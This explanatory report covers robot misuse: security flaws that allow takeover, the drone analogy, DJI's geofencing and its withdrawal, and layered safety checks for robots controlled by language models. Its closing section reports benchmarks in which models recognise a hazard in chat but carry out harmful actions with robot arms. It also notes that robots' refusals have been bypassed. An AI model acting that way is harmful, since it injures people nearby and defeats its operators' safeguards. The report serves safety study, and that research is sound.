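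Besides spying by owners, Perlo and colleagues warn about people inside companies and governments who could follow somebody's movements around the clock. Martim Brandão, a robotics lecturer at King's College London, told Hart (2025), in *Europol imagines robot crime waves in 2035*, that he was more concerned about police and intelligence agencies exploiting flaws in robots than about terrorists doing so.

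### Takeover of someone else's robot

The evidence on robots comes from security research. *Testimony of Michael Robbins* (Robbins, 2026), given to a US House subcommittee in July, summarises the main findings. Researchers reported in 2025 that a leading Chinese robot dog had an undocumented way for outsiders to reach its cameras and controls. Later research found Chinese humanoids sending data to servers in China at regular intervals, and a flaw that would let an attacker take over whole fleets of connected robots.

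Robbins runs AUVSI, a trade association for the drone and robot industries, whose members include American robot makers that would gain if Congress restricted their Chinese competitors. All his examples involve Chinese products, so they can't show whether other countries' robots are any more secure. But independent security researchers found the flaws, so Robbins's interest is not a reason to doubt them.

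Robbins calls these concerns "documented, not hypothetical". The flaws are documented, but his testimony gives no case of a criminal using one against somebody's robot. Such attacks have happened with simpler machines. In 2024, hackers got into Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes and shouted racist abuse through the speakers.

Unitree said in September 2025 that it had fixed most of the flaws users had reported and would send out updates. The American government has concentrated on the companies. In June 2026 the Department of Defense put Unitree and other Chinese robot makers on its list of Chinese military companies, and the House is considering the GUARD Act, which would require a security review of certain advanced robots and their control software. Restricting sales may keep more of these robots from arriving, but the robots people already own would still need updates,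 which their owners would have to install.

Police forces expect takeovers to become a problem. In December 2025, Europol, the European Union's police agency, published a report that imagines policing in 2035. According to Hart, it describes criminals hijacking care robots to spy on families, gather sensitive information or groom children. The report also predicts that the police will struggle to tell whether a robot's bad behaviour was deliberate. Ten months later, the Cologne police were trying to work out who or what had been controlling the R1, though that case was much more ordinary than anything in the report.

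Experts who spoke to Hart questioned some of Europol's scenarios. Brandão thought criminals could plausibly use hacked home robots for spying and blackmail, because the robots will be numerous and rely on the internet, and added that similar incidents had already occurred. Brandão was less sure about predictions of terrorist attacks with drones salvaged from wars, or of violent crowds attacking machines, and knew of no evidence for them. Giovanni Luca Masala, a roboticist at the University of Kent, said that the spread of robots would also depend on cost and on whether companies could mass-produce them.

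Europol's report is more solid on the present, but that part is mostly about drones and vehicles. Riehle (2026) writes in *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems* that Europol dates organised crime's use of unmanned systems in the air, on the ground and under water to 2022. Hart's present-day examples are drones, autonomous vehicles and a smugglers' submarine, not humanoids or robot dogs. Europol also finds that the police have little ability to counter such machines when criminals use them at scale, partly because rules and training lag behind the technology.

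### Arming by the user

People have armed commercial robots, but they have done so openly. US Marines experimented with firing a rocket from a Chinese-made robot dog sold online, and in 2024 the public could buy a robot dog with a flamethrower for $9,420. These cases show only that commercial robots can be armed, whereas by 2017 Islamic State was already attacking an army with modified hobby drones.

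### The argument from drones to robots

Many people who worry about robots point to drones. Alt and colleagues give terrorists' abuse of civilian drones as an example of how intelligent machines could cause harm on a large scale once they are common. Robbins based most of his testimony on the comparison. Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. Consumer drones were cheap and kept getting cheaper, and the same is happening with robots.
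2. Drones and robots both have many legitimate uses.
3. Chinese companies dominate both markets.
4. Drones and robots both depend on software.
5. Armed groups, extremists and criminals misused drones.
6. So people like them will misuse robots in the same way.

The comparison depends on whether drones and robots share the features that led people to misuse drones. For example, cheap robots are much more worrying if people misused drones because drones were cheap than if they misused them because they can fly.

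Robbins reports that Unitree's average selling price for a humanoid fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to about $25,000 in 2025, though part of the drop may come from buyers choosing smaller models. Unitree's R1 went on sale in July 2025 at $5,900, and the cheapest version now costs $4,900. That is still about five times the price of DJI's first Phantom in 2013, but some robot dogs cost much less than the R1.

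Paying five times the price matters much less to a livestreamer who uses the same robot every night than to an armed group that expects to lose its machines. Islamic State could fly 70 drones in one day because it could afford to replace them. Robots also have more parts that can fail. A quadcopter has four rotors and few other moving parts, while a humanoid has many joints and can damage itself if it loses its balance. The premise holds for people who want to keep and reuse the machine, but so far it is weak for people who expect to lose it.

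Robots, like drones, have legitimate uses. WGAU's *Robot dog helps lead police to arrest metro Atlanta murder suspect* (2026) reports that the company Undaunted is providing 134 robot dogs to guard apartment complexes around Atlanta. Universities buy robots for teaching, and shops buy them to greet customers. Someone who orders a robot online to misuse it looks like any other buyer, as people who misused drones did. A government that banned robots would have to justify the ban to all the legitimate buyers.

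A small drone at a hundred metres is hard to see and harder to trace, but people stare at a humanoid walking down the street, and many take out their phones. That will change as robots become familiar, and a guard robot in an apartment complex may already pass without notice. For now, because robots have legitimate uses, it is much easier to buy one without raising suspicion than to use one in public without being noticed.

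DJI had about 90% of the world consumer drone market when serious American restrictions arrived, and Chinese companies made about 90% of the humanoids shipped in 2025, according to Robbins. But DJI was one company, while several Chinese companies make humanoids. Unitree, the best-known Chinese robot maker, says it shipped about 5,500 humanoids in 2025, which is between a third and two-fifths of the world total, depending on the estimate of the total. AgiBot shipped more than 8,600 in the first half of 2026. In 2017 DJI alone could limit flights over Iraq and Syria for a large part of the drones there. A similar decision on robots would need several companies to agree, or the Chinese government to order it.

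The larger problem is that this premise has little to do with misuse by owners. Islamic State did not buy DJI drones because they were Chinese, and would have bought the same aircraft from a Danish company. Chinese dominance does support the different conclusion that Robbins draws from it. Robbins says that Chinese law requires companies to help the state's intelligence work, so Chinese robots in American factories and homes could become tools of the Chinese state, and that removing them will cost more every year that Americans keep buying them. Even if Robbins is right, we still don't know whether extremists will use robots.

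Drones and robots both run on software that their makers can change after the sale, and robots depend on it more heavily. This makes takeover possible, as the disclosed flaws show, but it also gives makers a way to limit misuse. An intruder may be able to use the same link that a maker uses to send safety updates. Alt and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma. Without permanent connections, shutting down a fleet may mean visiting warehouses, hospitals and private homes one by one, but with them the robots are more exposed to attack and spying. Dependence on software explains how someone might misuse a robot and how someone else might stop it, but not why anyone would want to misuse one.

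The argument therefore depends mostly on its first two premises. Drone misuse did spread partly because drones were cheap and buying one looked innocent. Robots are getting cheaper, and buying one already looks innocent. But neither a low price nor an innocent-looking purchase was enough by itself. Plenty of cheap, ordinary products never became popular with armed groups, and the drone record gives a fairly clear idea of why drones did.

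### Drones fly over barriers

Drones appealed to plotters because they could get past the security around a guarded target. In war, a drone's view from above was as valuable as its explosives. Robots offer neither advantage. A fence that is useless against a drone stops a robot about as well as it stops a person, and a guard has much more time to react to something that walks. Robots also cannot look over a wall or fly away to escape.

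This removes the main reason to expect robot misuse to follow the path of drone misuse, from scouting to smuggling to attacks on protected places. A robot that had to get into a guarded site from outside would face the same obstacles as a human intruder and be worse at overcoming most of them. Better robots might change that, but they would have to improve in much more than price.

The analogy with drones is also weaker for now because armed groups tended to adopt drones after groups they were connected to, and no armed group seems to have set an example with robots yet. If one did so successfully, the practice could spread quickly, as it did with drones after 2014, so the fact that armed groups don't seem to be using robots today is little reassurance about 2030.

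### Robots work inside homes

Unlike a drone outside the window, a household robot is something people invite into their homes, and they may leave it on all day near children and people who need care. Robbins emphasizes this difference, despite pressing the comparison with drones harder than almost anyone. Ground robots work in homes, workplaces and factories instead of overhead, and they can grasp, carry and open things as well as watch.

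For harm in the home, smart cameras and speakers are a better comparison for robots than drones are. The person misusing them is usually someone the victim knows or a hacker who got hold of a password, and neither has to get past a physical barrier. Government controls on drones mostly protect places such as airports, prisons and stadiums, and a list of forbidden places does not help someone whose abuser lives in the same house.

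Business-owned robots fall somewhere in between. The 134 robot dogs in Atlanta patrol residential properties with the permission of whoever runs the buildings. Residents have to trust both the company that operates the robots and the security of the robots themselves.

### A language model supplies skill

Drones' flight computers removed the hardest part of flying, but pilots still had to learn the rest, and some ruined their own plots by making mistakes. A person who can tell a robot what to do in a sentence has less to learn and fewer chances to make mistakes. This makes robots more worrying than drones, and the difference will matter more as models improve.

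It is hard to judge from the drone record how much more misuse easier controls would allow, because lack of flying skill rarely stopped plotters. The police usually caught them first, and easier controls would not have changed that. They would help people who gave up because the work was too difficult and whom no security service was watching, but nobody knows how many such people there are. A robot's hands also limit what it can do, so it may drop an object and fail even when a model has planned the task well.

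### A hosted model lets its provider see and refuse requests

When a robot's language model runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can see what the owner asks for. Drone makers rarely had comparable information. A flight over a factory looks much the same whether the pilot is inspecting the roof or planning a burglary, but people who put a request into words often reveal its purpose. The provider can refuse such a request and keep it as evidence.

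Several things weaken this advantage. Alt and colleagues point out that the same instruction can be safe in one room and dangerous in another, so the model may need to understand what the robot's cameras show as well as the words. An owner may also switch to a model that runs on the robot itself, or use a handheld controller. If the Cologne suspects were steering the R1 by hand, the provider of its language model would not have seen their commands.

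Even where it works, monitoring requests for abuse puts users' privacy at risk. A provider that can read requests from inside people's homes holds the kind of information that Perlo and colleagues worry about. Keeping more of it gives the provider a better chance of noticing an abuser, but also leaves more for a hacker, an employee or a government to take.

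## Location limits built in by the manufacturer

The manufacturer DJI introduced the first widespread control on consumer drones in 2013, when it began shipping them with software that kept them away from airports. It later added prisons, power stations and other sensitive places. No American or European law required this. Between January 2024 and early 2026, DJI replaced the blocks with warnings in nearly all its markets. There is more than a decade of experience with the blocks, but little since their removal.

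### Geofencing and geo-awareness

Geofencing is software that stops a drone from taking off in listed places or flying into them. Geo-awareness software only warns the pilot about those places. News reports and policy papers often confuse the two, but the difference matters for misuse because a warning helps a careless pilot who didn't know about an airport but doesn't stop one who is targeting it deliberately.

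The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019), which sets design requirements for drones sold in the EU, defines geo-awareness as a function that detects a possible breach of airspace limits and alerts the pilot. In March 2026 the European standards body, CEN, published technical requirements for these alerts. CEN's *Aerospace series* treats geofencing, which changes the drone's path without pilot action, as optional. A drone with geofencing must still give the alerts.

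Engineers can also confine a machine to a permitted area instead, which they call geocaging. CEN's *Aerospace series* (2025) includes a separate standard for it. Geocaging played little part in the history of consumer drones, but it suits some robots better than a list of forbidden places.

### How DJI's system worked

The drone found its position by satellite, and the software compared that position with a map of zones. *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) explains that if the drone was in or near a restricted area, the app warned the user and the drone would not go in.

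DroneDeploy's *No Fly Zones / Restricted Areas*, a help page from a drone-mapping software company, lists four types of DJI zone. In warning and enhanced warning zones, the pilot got a message. In authorisation zones, the drone stayed on the ground until the pilot unlocked it. In restricted zones, the strictest type, the pilot had to apply to DJI and wait for someone there to review the request and issue a licence.

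In November 2015, DJI introduced a way for users to unlock restricted areas, because many people had good reasons to fly in them. An airline, for example, might want to inspect its own aircraft with a drone. To unlock an area, a user registered with DJI using a phone number and a credit card. This probably also discouraged some misuse by connecting the flight to a real person.

The same update added temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires and stadiums during events. A startup called AirMap supplied the data. The map's accuracy therefore depended on how recently it had been updated, which mattered most for fires, because they start without notice and move.

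Determined users could evade the limits, as the Lowy Institute points out.

### Why DJI kept adding zones

DJI expanded its geofencing system after a series of embarrassing incidents. In January 2015 a drone crashed on the White House lawn, and DJI added new zones that year and the next, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). In August 2015 the US Department of Homeland Security issued an alert after drones flew close to airliners at New York's Kennedy Airport three days in a row. Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in America, but it stalled.

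3D Robotics, an American rival of DJI, introduced geofencing in November, the same week that DJI announced its update. Hexo, a smaller company, supported geofencing but had not fully built it. Kevin Pomfret, a lawyer who worked on unmanned aircraft, told Leswing that the industry had recognised officials' worries and might be hoping to hold off "draconian legislation".

If Pomfret was right, the threat of a compulsory rule helped produce the voluntary one, so a company would have less reason to keep the voluntary rule once the threat had gone.

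### The limits over Iraq and Syria

In 2017, while Islamic State was attacking the Iraqi army with quadcopters, DJI reportedly made large parts of Iraq and Syria no-fly zones. This was the most ambitious use of geofencing against misuse because it targeted an armed group rather than careless hobbyists.

No published study seems to have shown whether DJI's change worked. Armed drone attacks fell sharply the next year, but by then Islamic State had also lost the cities it was defending. Comparing monthly attack counts before and after the change would be a better test, though it would still have to account for the fighting. Islamic State also had its own drone unit, so it was better able than most users to get around a software limit.

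Even if the location limits worked, they would have restricted both sides in a battle. Iraqi forces were also flying consumer quadcopters.

### From blocks to warnings

DJI withdrew the system in stages.

| Date | Where blocks became warnings |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | The UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, France and Germany |
| June 2024 | Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg |
| January 2025 | The United States and the remaining EU countries |
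| From November 2025 | All remaining international markets |

The dates for Europe and the United States come from DJI (2025), and the final stage comes from a later DJI announcement (2025). DJI also planned to close its unlocking service in early 2026 because there would be nothing left to unlock.

DJI's announcement of the last step covers "international markets" and does not mention mainland China, where the law is different. The Lowy Institute's description of the step as global is therefore probably slightly too broad.

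### DJI's reasons

DJI published a defence of the American change within days, writing that its system was, and always had been, a tool for education and not for enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with the company's 2015 statement that its drones would by default not take off in or fly into places that raised safety or security concerns, because software that keeps a drone on the ground is enforcing a restriction.

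Its first reason was that aviation regulators hold the pilot responsible for a flight. That is true, but a block on the drone may still be justified, just as towns build speed bumps even though drivers are responsible for their speed.

The second reason, delay, is stronger. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs an automated service that can immediately approve a flight near an airport. A pilot with that approval still had to apply to DJI and wait for a manual review, and DJI says the delay was worst for public safety agencies during life-saving work. Linking DJI's unlocking to the FAA's approvals might have solved most of the problem without removing the blocks, though the FAA would have had to cooperate.

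DJI also said that its airport zones followed an international template and did not always match the FAA's map, which confused pilots. The mismatch was a good reason to change the map but not to drop the blocks, because DJI switched to the FAA's data in the same update.

The company added that Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity and position, now made it easier for the authorities to enforce the rules themselves.

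Some people suspected another motive, because the American government was moving towards restricting DJI's sales. The heise article *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* (2025) said it was unclear whether DJI had lost interest in helping to protect American airspace. DJI denied that politics had any part in the decision. The timing mostly supports DJI's denial, because it began the same change in Europe a year earlier.

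A simpler explanation is that geofencing was expensive for DJI and annoyed its customers. The company had to maintain the zones and review applications, while most of the benefit went to airports, prisons and firefighters. An FAA spokesperson confirmed at the time that the agency "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers" (PetaPixel, *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely*, 2025).

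### The critics and the Los Angeles collision

Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's policy work, was one of the strongest critics of the change. Schulman wrote that there had been "substantial evidence over the years" that automatic geofencing contributed significantly to aviation safety, and expected the change to matter most for pilots who knew little about airspace rules. Schulman was in a good position to know, but DJI does not seem to have published how many flights its software blocked, so outsiders can't check the claim.

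Engadget noted that DJI's old geofencing system covered drones weighing less than 250 grams. Remote ID, its supposed replacement, does not reliably cover them because their pilots can switch it off.

A few days before the American change, a small DJI drone hit a "Super Scooper", an aircraft that drops water on wildfires, over Los Angeles. The collision damaged the aircraft's wing and put it out of service for a time. According to DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025), the collision raised alarm about unauthorised drone flights during emergencies. Because the drone may not have been broadcasting its identity, the FBI said it would have to use investigative methods to find the pilot.

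The collision is weaker evidence against DJI's decision than it looks, because it happened while the old system was still in place. The critics can fairly say that it showed how much damage one small drone can do in the wrong place. But geofencing did not keep this drone away from a wildfire, even though DJI had promised in 2015 that the system would cover wildfires.

### Incidents before and after

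Nobody has shown whether removing the blocks caused more incidents. Figures collected by the Lowy Institute allow a rough comparison of incidents before and after the removal.

Drone incidents were common before DJI ended its geofencing. Between 2015 and 2019, drones made at least 57 incursions over two dozen American nuclear sites. Drones shut down major London airports in 2018 and 2019, at least five years after DJI introduced its airport zones. In 2024, the last full year of American geofencing, drones intruded on 100 US military installations about 350 times. In 2025, after the change, many European airports had to stop flights because of drones.

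These figures show that many incidents happened despite geofencing. They don't show how many it stopped, because a drone that never takes off produces no report. They also include different kinds of aircraft. In the American military cases, the authorities never identified the operators, so nobody knows how many of the drones came from DJI. Governments may have been behind some of the European incidents, and a hobby drone's software would be irrelevant to those.

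Growth in the number of drones also makes the comparison harder. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) reports that the EU had more than two million registered operators by the end of 2024, about 20% more than a year earlier. Incidents would probably have increased at that rate even if nothing else had changed.

DJI's own claim that Europe had seen "no evidence of increased risk" has the same weakness. DJI made it in January 2025, when the change had been in force for a year in some countries and about six months in others, and did not say how it had looked for evidence. The lack of a visible increase is mildly reassuring about careless pilots, since removing a very effective barrier should have caused one fairly soon. It provides almost no evidence about deliberate misuse, which is too rare for one year's figures to reveal a change.

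### Whether any law required geofencing

Judging by the rules themselves, the Lowy Institute and DJI are both partly wrong about whether regulators mandate geofencing. The Lowy Institute says that rules in several places, including the EU, the UK and the US, mandate it. DJI says regulators never chose to do so.

The EU regulation requires geo-awareness but leaves geofencing optional. A drone in class C1, which mostly means models under 900 grams, must be able to load official data on restricted areas and must warn the pilot of a possible breach. If the maker includes geofencing software, which limits where the drone can go, that software must work smoothly with the flight controls and inform the pilot of what it is doing.

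Drones in the lightest class, C0, which weigh under 250 grams, do not even have to give the warnings. The regulation also leaves out home-built drones. British law inherited the EU's definition of geo-awareness. In the US, the Remote ID rules that the Lowy Institute cites require a drone to identify itself but do not require it to stay out of any area.

DJI was wrong to imply that no regulator had ever required software that limits where drones can fly. China, DJI's home country, published its first compulsory national standard for civilian drones in June 2023, and it took effect a year later. The standard sets requirements in 17 areas, including "electronic fences", according to Xinhua's *China publishes first mandatory national standard for civil drone industry* (2023). Xinhua does not explain what the fences must do, so the standard may not require them to block flights completely.

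DJI could remove the blocks from drones that people already owned because EU law had never required them. Under the EU regulation, a maker may update a drone's software only if the drone still complies afterwards, so removing the warnings from a C1 drone would break the rule.

Governments have since moved a little way back towards location limits:

- The European Commission plans to assess the technical conditions for future geofencing, and is considering geo-awareness for all drones above 100 grams. Its stated aim is to stop "compliant drones from unintentionally entering" sensitive areas, which leaves out anyone doing it on purpose.
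- In June 2026 the EU's aviation safety agency circulated a draft that would amend the two main drone regulations, as DroneXL (2026) reported. It would bring nearly every camera drone into registration, operator training and Remote ID.
- The FAA has proposed letting critical sites obtain a legal ban on drone flights within their own property lines, generally up to 400 feet above the ground. sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) calls this a "virtual no trespassing sign". The ban would bind pilots, not manufacturers.

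### What a location limit needs

DJI's record suggests that a location limit can prevent misuse only if five conditions hold. The harm must depend on the place, someone must be able to list the forbidden places, the machine must be able to work out where it is, and the maker must keep the limit in force. Competing products must also have a similar limit, or people who object to it will buy a product without one.

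Consumer drones met the first three conditions unusually well, at least near guarded sites. Flying a drone is more dangerous near an airport than over an empty field, aviation authorities already publish maps of restricted airspace, and a drone outdoors usually has a good satellite signal. But a list of restricted sites couldn't stop a pilot from filming the neighbours, because their garden was not on it.

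The fourth condition held for about a decade, and the fifth only partly. DJI's size made up for that. It had about 70% of the world consumer market by the Lowy Institute's figure and about 90% by the one Robbins gives. Its decision to build in location limits therefore covered most consumer drones, and its later change of mind removed most of the protection.

| Condition | Robot in a home | Robot in a factory | Robot in the street |
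|---|---|---|---|
| Harm depends on place | Rarely | Partly | Rarely |
| Someone can list the places | Only the household | Yes, the employer | A few places |
| The machine can locate itself | Yes, on its own map | Yes | Not always precisely |
| The limit stays in force | Unknown | Yes, if the employer wants it | Unknown |
| Competing products have it | No sign yet | Hardly matters | No sign yet |

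### In a home

Location limits cannot distinguish a home robot being used to spy on a partner from one tidying up, because both activities happen in rooms where the robot is supposed to be.

Some robot vacuum cleaners already let owners mark areas on a map where the machine shouldn't go. A similar feature on a humanoid robot could keep it away from the stairs or out of a lodger's room. But the owner can remove the limit, so it offers no protection from the owner. An outsider who takes over the owner's account could probably remove it too.

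A maker could instead build in some limits that owners cannot change, such as keeping the camera off in bathrooms. No authority could supply a map of people's bathrooms, so the robot would have to recognise the room from its camera images. A robot with a language model may be able to do that, which a drone in 2013 could not. But it would sometimes get the room wrong, and it might need to use the camera to find out that the camera should be off. The limit would also have to allow exceptions, because some owners may have bought the robot to help them in the bathroom.

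### In a factory

Location limits work best in factories and warehouses, where the employer controls the building, has an accurate map and can decide where each robot needs to go. Confining a robot to approved areas (geocaging) works better there than listing forbidden places. A robot that moves boxes between two conveyors, for example, has no reason to leave the area around them.

The employer also has its own reasons to keep the limit in force. It is responsible for its workers, and keeping a robot in its bay protects its staff and stock, whereas DJI paid for a system that mainly protected other people. The employer doesn't depend on the manufacturer's goodwill, and it doesn't matter much what other companies' robots can do.

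But most misuse will probably happen outside factories. In a factory, a boundary mainly prevents accidents. It would also contain a robot that an outsider had taken over, unless the outsider could change the boundary too, so it makes sense to keep that setting separate from the robot's everyday controls. It would do little to stop a hijacked robot from staying inside the boundary and sending pictures of the production line to a competitor.

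### In the street

The alleged groping in Cologne shows how little location limits would do to prevent this kind of harm on a pavement. The R1 was on a public street where both robots and people were allowed. The harm depended on the girl standing next to the robot, which could have happened anywhere in the city.

Authorities could list some places, such as schools, and tell makers to keep robots out of them. This would be harder than it was for airports because in most countries one aviation authority decides where drones may fly and publishes the result, while councils, shops, landlords and householders each control access to different places on the ground. Many of them will want robots for some jobs. A school might ban a stranger's humanoid but use its own in science lessons, so the list would need exceptions from the start. DJI's experience with police and fire services suggests that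 when exceptions are slow to arrive, the limit becomes unpopular with the people who have the best claim to an exception.

Location limits for robots on the ground would also have to be more precise than those for drones. DJI's zones around airports could be wide, so an error of several metres made no difference. On the ground, a few metres can separate the pavement from a playground. Satellite positioning is often off by that much between tall buildings and is worse indoors, so the robot would need cameras or other sensors to correct the error.

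Software limits are also less necessary on the ground, where a locked gate already does much of the same work.

A limit covering a whole region might transfer better to robots. If an armed group started using commercial robots, makers could disable them across a war zone, as DJI reportedly tried to do with its drones in Iraq and Syria. This requires only a robot's rough position and a short list of regions. But several makers would have to act together, and nobody has shown that DJI's limits had an effect.

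### Limits without a map

The EU regulation does set some compulsory limits that apply everywhere. A C0 drone must be unable to climb more than 120 metres above its take-off point or to fly faster than 19 metres a second. These limits need no zones, unlocking service or updates, and a maker cannot legally remove them with a software update.

Limits on a robot's walking speed and the force of its arms would be the closest equivalent to location limits on drones. They would apply in homes, factories and streets, and would reduce the harm a robot could do with its body. They would not affect spying, which needs neither speed nor strength. Rules about what a robot may be asked to do address spying more directly, since a model can sometimes recognise a harmful request wherever the robot is.

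## Refusals and safety checks in language-model-controlled robots

Checking whether an order to a robot is harmful is much harder than enforcing a location limit, which depends only on where the machine is. But such checks could prevent kinds of misuse that have nothing to do with location.

### Where a check can sit

Suppose someone tells a home robot to put a pan of hot soup on the table, and a toddler has just climbed onto a chair beside it. There are four places between the sentence and the arm where something could stop the robot:

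- The model's own refusal. The provider trains the model to decline harmful requests, so the model may notice the child and say no.
- Written rules. The robot's maker can add text that the model reads before every request, such as a rule against carrying hot liquids near children.
- A separate safety layer. Another program, sometimes with its own language model, reviews the plan before the robot moves and can block or change it.
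- Fixed limits. Software or hardware close to the motors caps speed and force, or keeps the arm a set distance from people, whatever the plan is.

Refusals and written rules both rely on the model that does the planning, so if it misjudges the scene, nothing else catches the mistake. Researchers have also bypassed the refusals of commercial robots. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) makes the general objection that training a model, however well, doesn't put a barrier between its decisions and the motors.

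A safety layer can be a barrier to misuse. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes one that reviews the robot's plan before it runs, then checks a list of conditions before and after every action. Once it finds a violation, it rejects all later actions, so the planning model can't restart the task with a new plan.

Fixed limits on a robot's movement are cruder than checks made by models, but they work even when every model is wrong. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) describes a module that engineers can add as the last step before movement. It kept several kinds of robot model within safe bounds with little loss of performance. But a robot can stay within such bounds and still hand somebody the wrong medicine.

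Vision-language-action models leave fewer places for a safety check because they output only movements. They can't refuse in words, and they produce no written plan for a safety layer to review. Engineers can still screen instructions before they reach the model, but in the tests in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), such screening caught mostly blunt requests and missed those that only implied harm. The same tests suggest that robot training weakens a model's ability to recognize harm. A simple statistical classifier could separate harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly using the original language model's internal signals, but much less well after robot training.

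### The chatbots of 2023

The best-known evaluation of refusals in robots is *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024), which King's College London publicised in 2025 when it appeared in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*. It tested four chatbots that were available in December 2023: Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, and HuggingChat running Meta's Llama 2.

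The researchers told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms, a camera and a voice, though no robot moved in these tests. They asked the chatbot to fill in a table rating how feasible each task on a list was. In another version of the test, the chatbot also said whether each task was acceptable. The list mixed ordinary chores, such as making coffee and washing dishes, with 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail, secret photography, domestic abuse and taking away a disabled person's mobility aid.

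HuggingChat rated 10 of the harmful tasks acceptable, ChatGPT 8, Gemini 3 and Copilot 1. All four rated removing the mobility aid acceptable, even though the request didn't mention its user's permission. Lindahl (2025), summarising the research for Carnegie Mellon University, notes that people who rely on such aids compare losing them to having a leg broken.

The chatbots rejected harmful tasks more reliably when the tasks were named as crimes than when they were only described. All four rejected a task labeled sexual predation, but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted regularly photographing a shower room. The chatbots also stopped more harmful tasks when the researchers asked whether each task was acceptable than when they asked only whether it was feasible.

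Azeem and colleagues ran each version only once per chatbot, which is enough for their purpose because they treat a single dangerous failure as proof that a system is unsafe, much as engineers would ground an aircraft if a critical part failed in its first few tests. Their results therefore show that these chatbots could fail, but give little evidence of how often they would. They also count the refusal of a harmless chore as a safe outcome, though an undesirable one. That makes sense in a safety test, but it leaves out how such refusals can determine whether people keep a control in place.

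### How much still holds for current models

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot and used another model to judge whether each response broke medical ethics. GPT-3.5's responses did so 93.3% of the time. The individual scores are now out of date, but newer models generally did better. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

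But even the best of the 72 models broke the rules in 17 of the 270 cases (6.3%), so none would pass a standard as strict as Azeem and colleagues'. Models also still respond differently when an order names a harm than when it describes one. Most families of models refused theft and destruction more reliably than orders that could pass for routine work, such as adjusting a medical device or delaying an emergency response.

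These models only wrote plans, but in the autumn of 2026 four groups of researchers let current models steer robot arms using camera images. Three of the four groups found that models which recognised a danger in conversation often went ahead with the dangerous action anyway.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on five tasks, such as heating a pressurised can and stabbing a doll. In text, the models refused 73% of requests. When they controlled a simulated robot, they refused 18% to 25%, depending on the control method. Results on a real robot were similar. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

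*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang et al., 2026) tested twelve models in 91 simulated household scenes where following a short instruction would cause harm. When asked directly, ten of the models judged more than 87% of the instructions risky, but when controlling the robot, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused more than 70% of the time. In about half of the harmful runs, the model's notes never mentioned the hazard or the victim. In one scene, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was told to close a microwave while a cat was in the way of the door. It planned to avoid the cat but hit it anyway.

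The researchers also tested eight vision-language-action models, which almost never refrained from attempting harmful tasks. Their harm rates were fairly low only because they failed at most tasks. When the researchers trained π0.5 on similar actions without any hazards, its harm rate rose from 19.0% to 34.6%.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a benchmark from Convergent Robotics, gives each model the same eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks in six forms, from a chat question to control of a simulated arm. Across six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in control of the arm. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate rose from 2% to 80%, while the two GPT models stayed at 10% or below.

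GPT-6 Astra was one of those two GPT models, yet it caused harm in 39.2% of the runs by Chang and colleagues. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) tested Astra on three dangerous household tasks, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. Astra did not refuse in any of the 15 attempts, and it completed the task in four.

These figures aren't strictly comparable because the tasks differ, but the software around the model probably also affects how often it refuses. Alt's simulated robot had ready-made skills, such as picking up and pouring, and could speak to its operator. In Grover's setup, the model had to work out joint movements one at a time, and its only way to stop was an option meant for impossible tasks. It mentioned grasping in 95% of its 464 decisions and the harm in three of them. The software can't be the full explanation, because the robot in the tests by Chang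 and colleagues also had ready-made skills and an explicit option to refuse. A provider's refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to how a robot running its model will behave.

Most of these tests are about accidents, since the person giving the order means no harm and the danger is in the scene. The scenes most relevant to misuse are those where the wording of the order alone revealed the harm. In those scenes, Claude Fable 5.2 refused 88.9% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 90.1%, while the average for all twelve models was 37.4%. So the best current models are fairly good at refusing an openly harmful order, but someone with a harmful purpose can leave it out of the order.

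### Why chatbot safety does not carry over

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, April 2026) offers an explanation for this kind of failure. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful whoever sends it, so a chatbot can learn to refuse it everywhere. But whether a robot's action is harmful depends on its surroundings. George Pappas, the senior researcher on the paper, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand (Penn Engineering, *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, 2026). The arm makes the same movement both times, so the robot has to take account of what is in the room.

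Chatbots also have to consider context, because a question about lethal doses can come from a nurse or a poisoner. But while a chatbot mostly has to guess at a person's intentions, a robot also has to understand its physical surroundings.

A model can understand its surroundings and still act unsafely. In 73% of Alt's unsafe runs, the model had pointed out the hazard before going ahead. In one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that mixing two liquids would release a toxic gas, poured them together and mentioned the gas in its report afterwards. It had the relevant context but gave the instruction priority over the danger.

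Robey and colleagues propose three defences: clearer written rules for the model, safety checkpoints at several stages of the robot's system, and training on data about safety.

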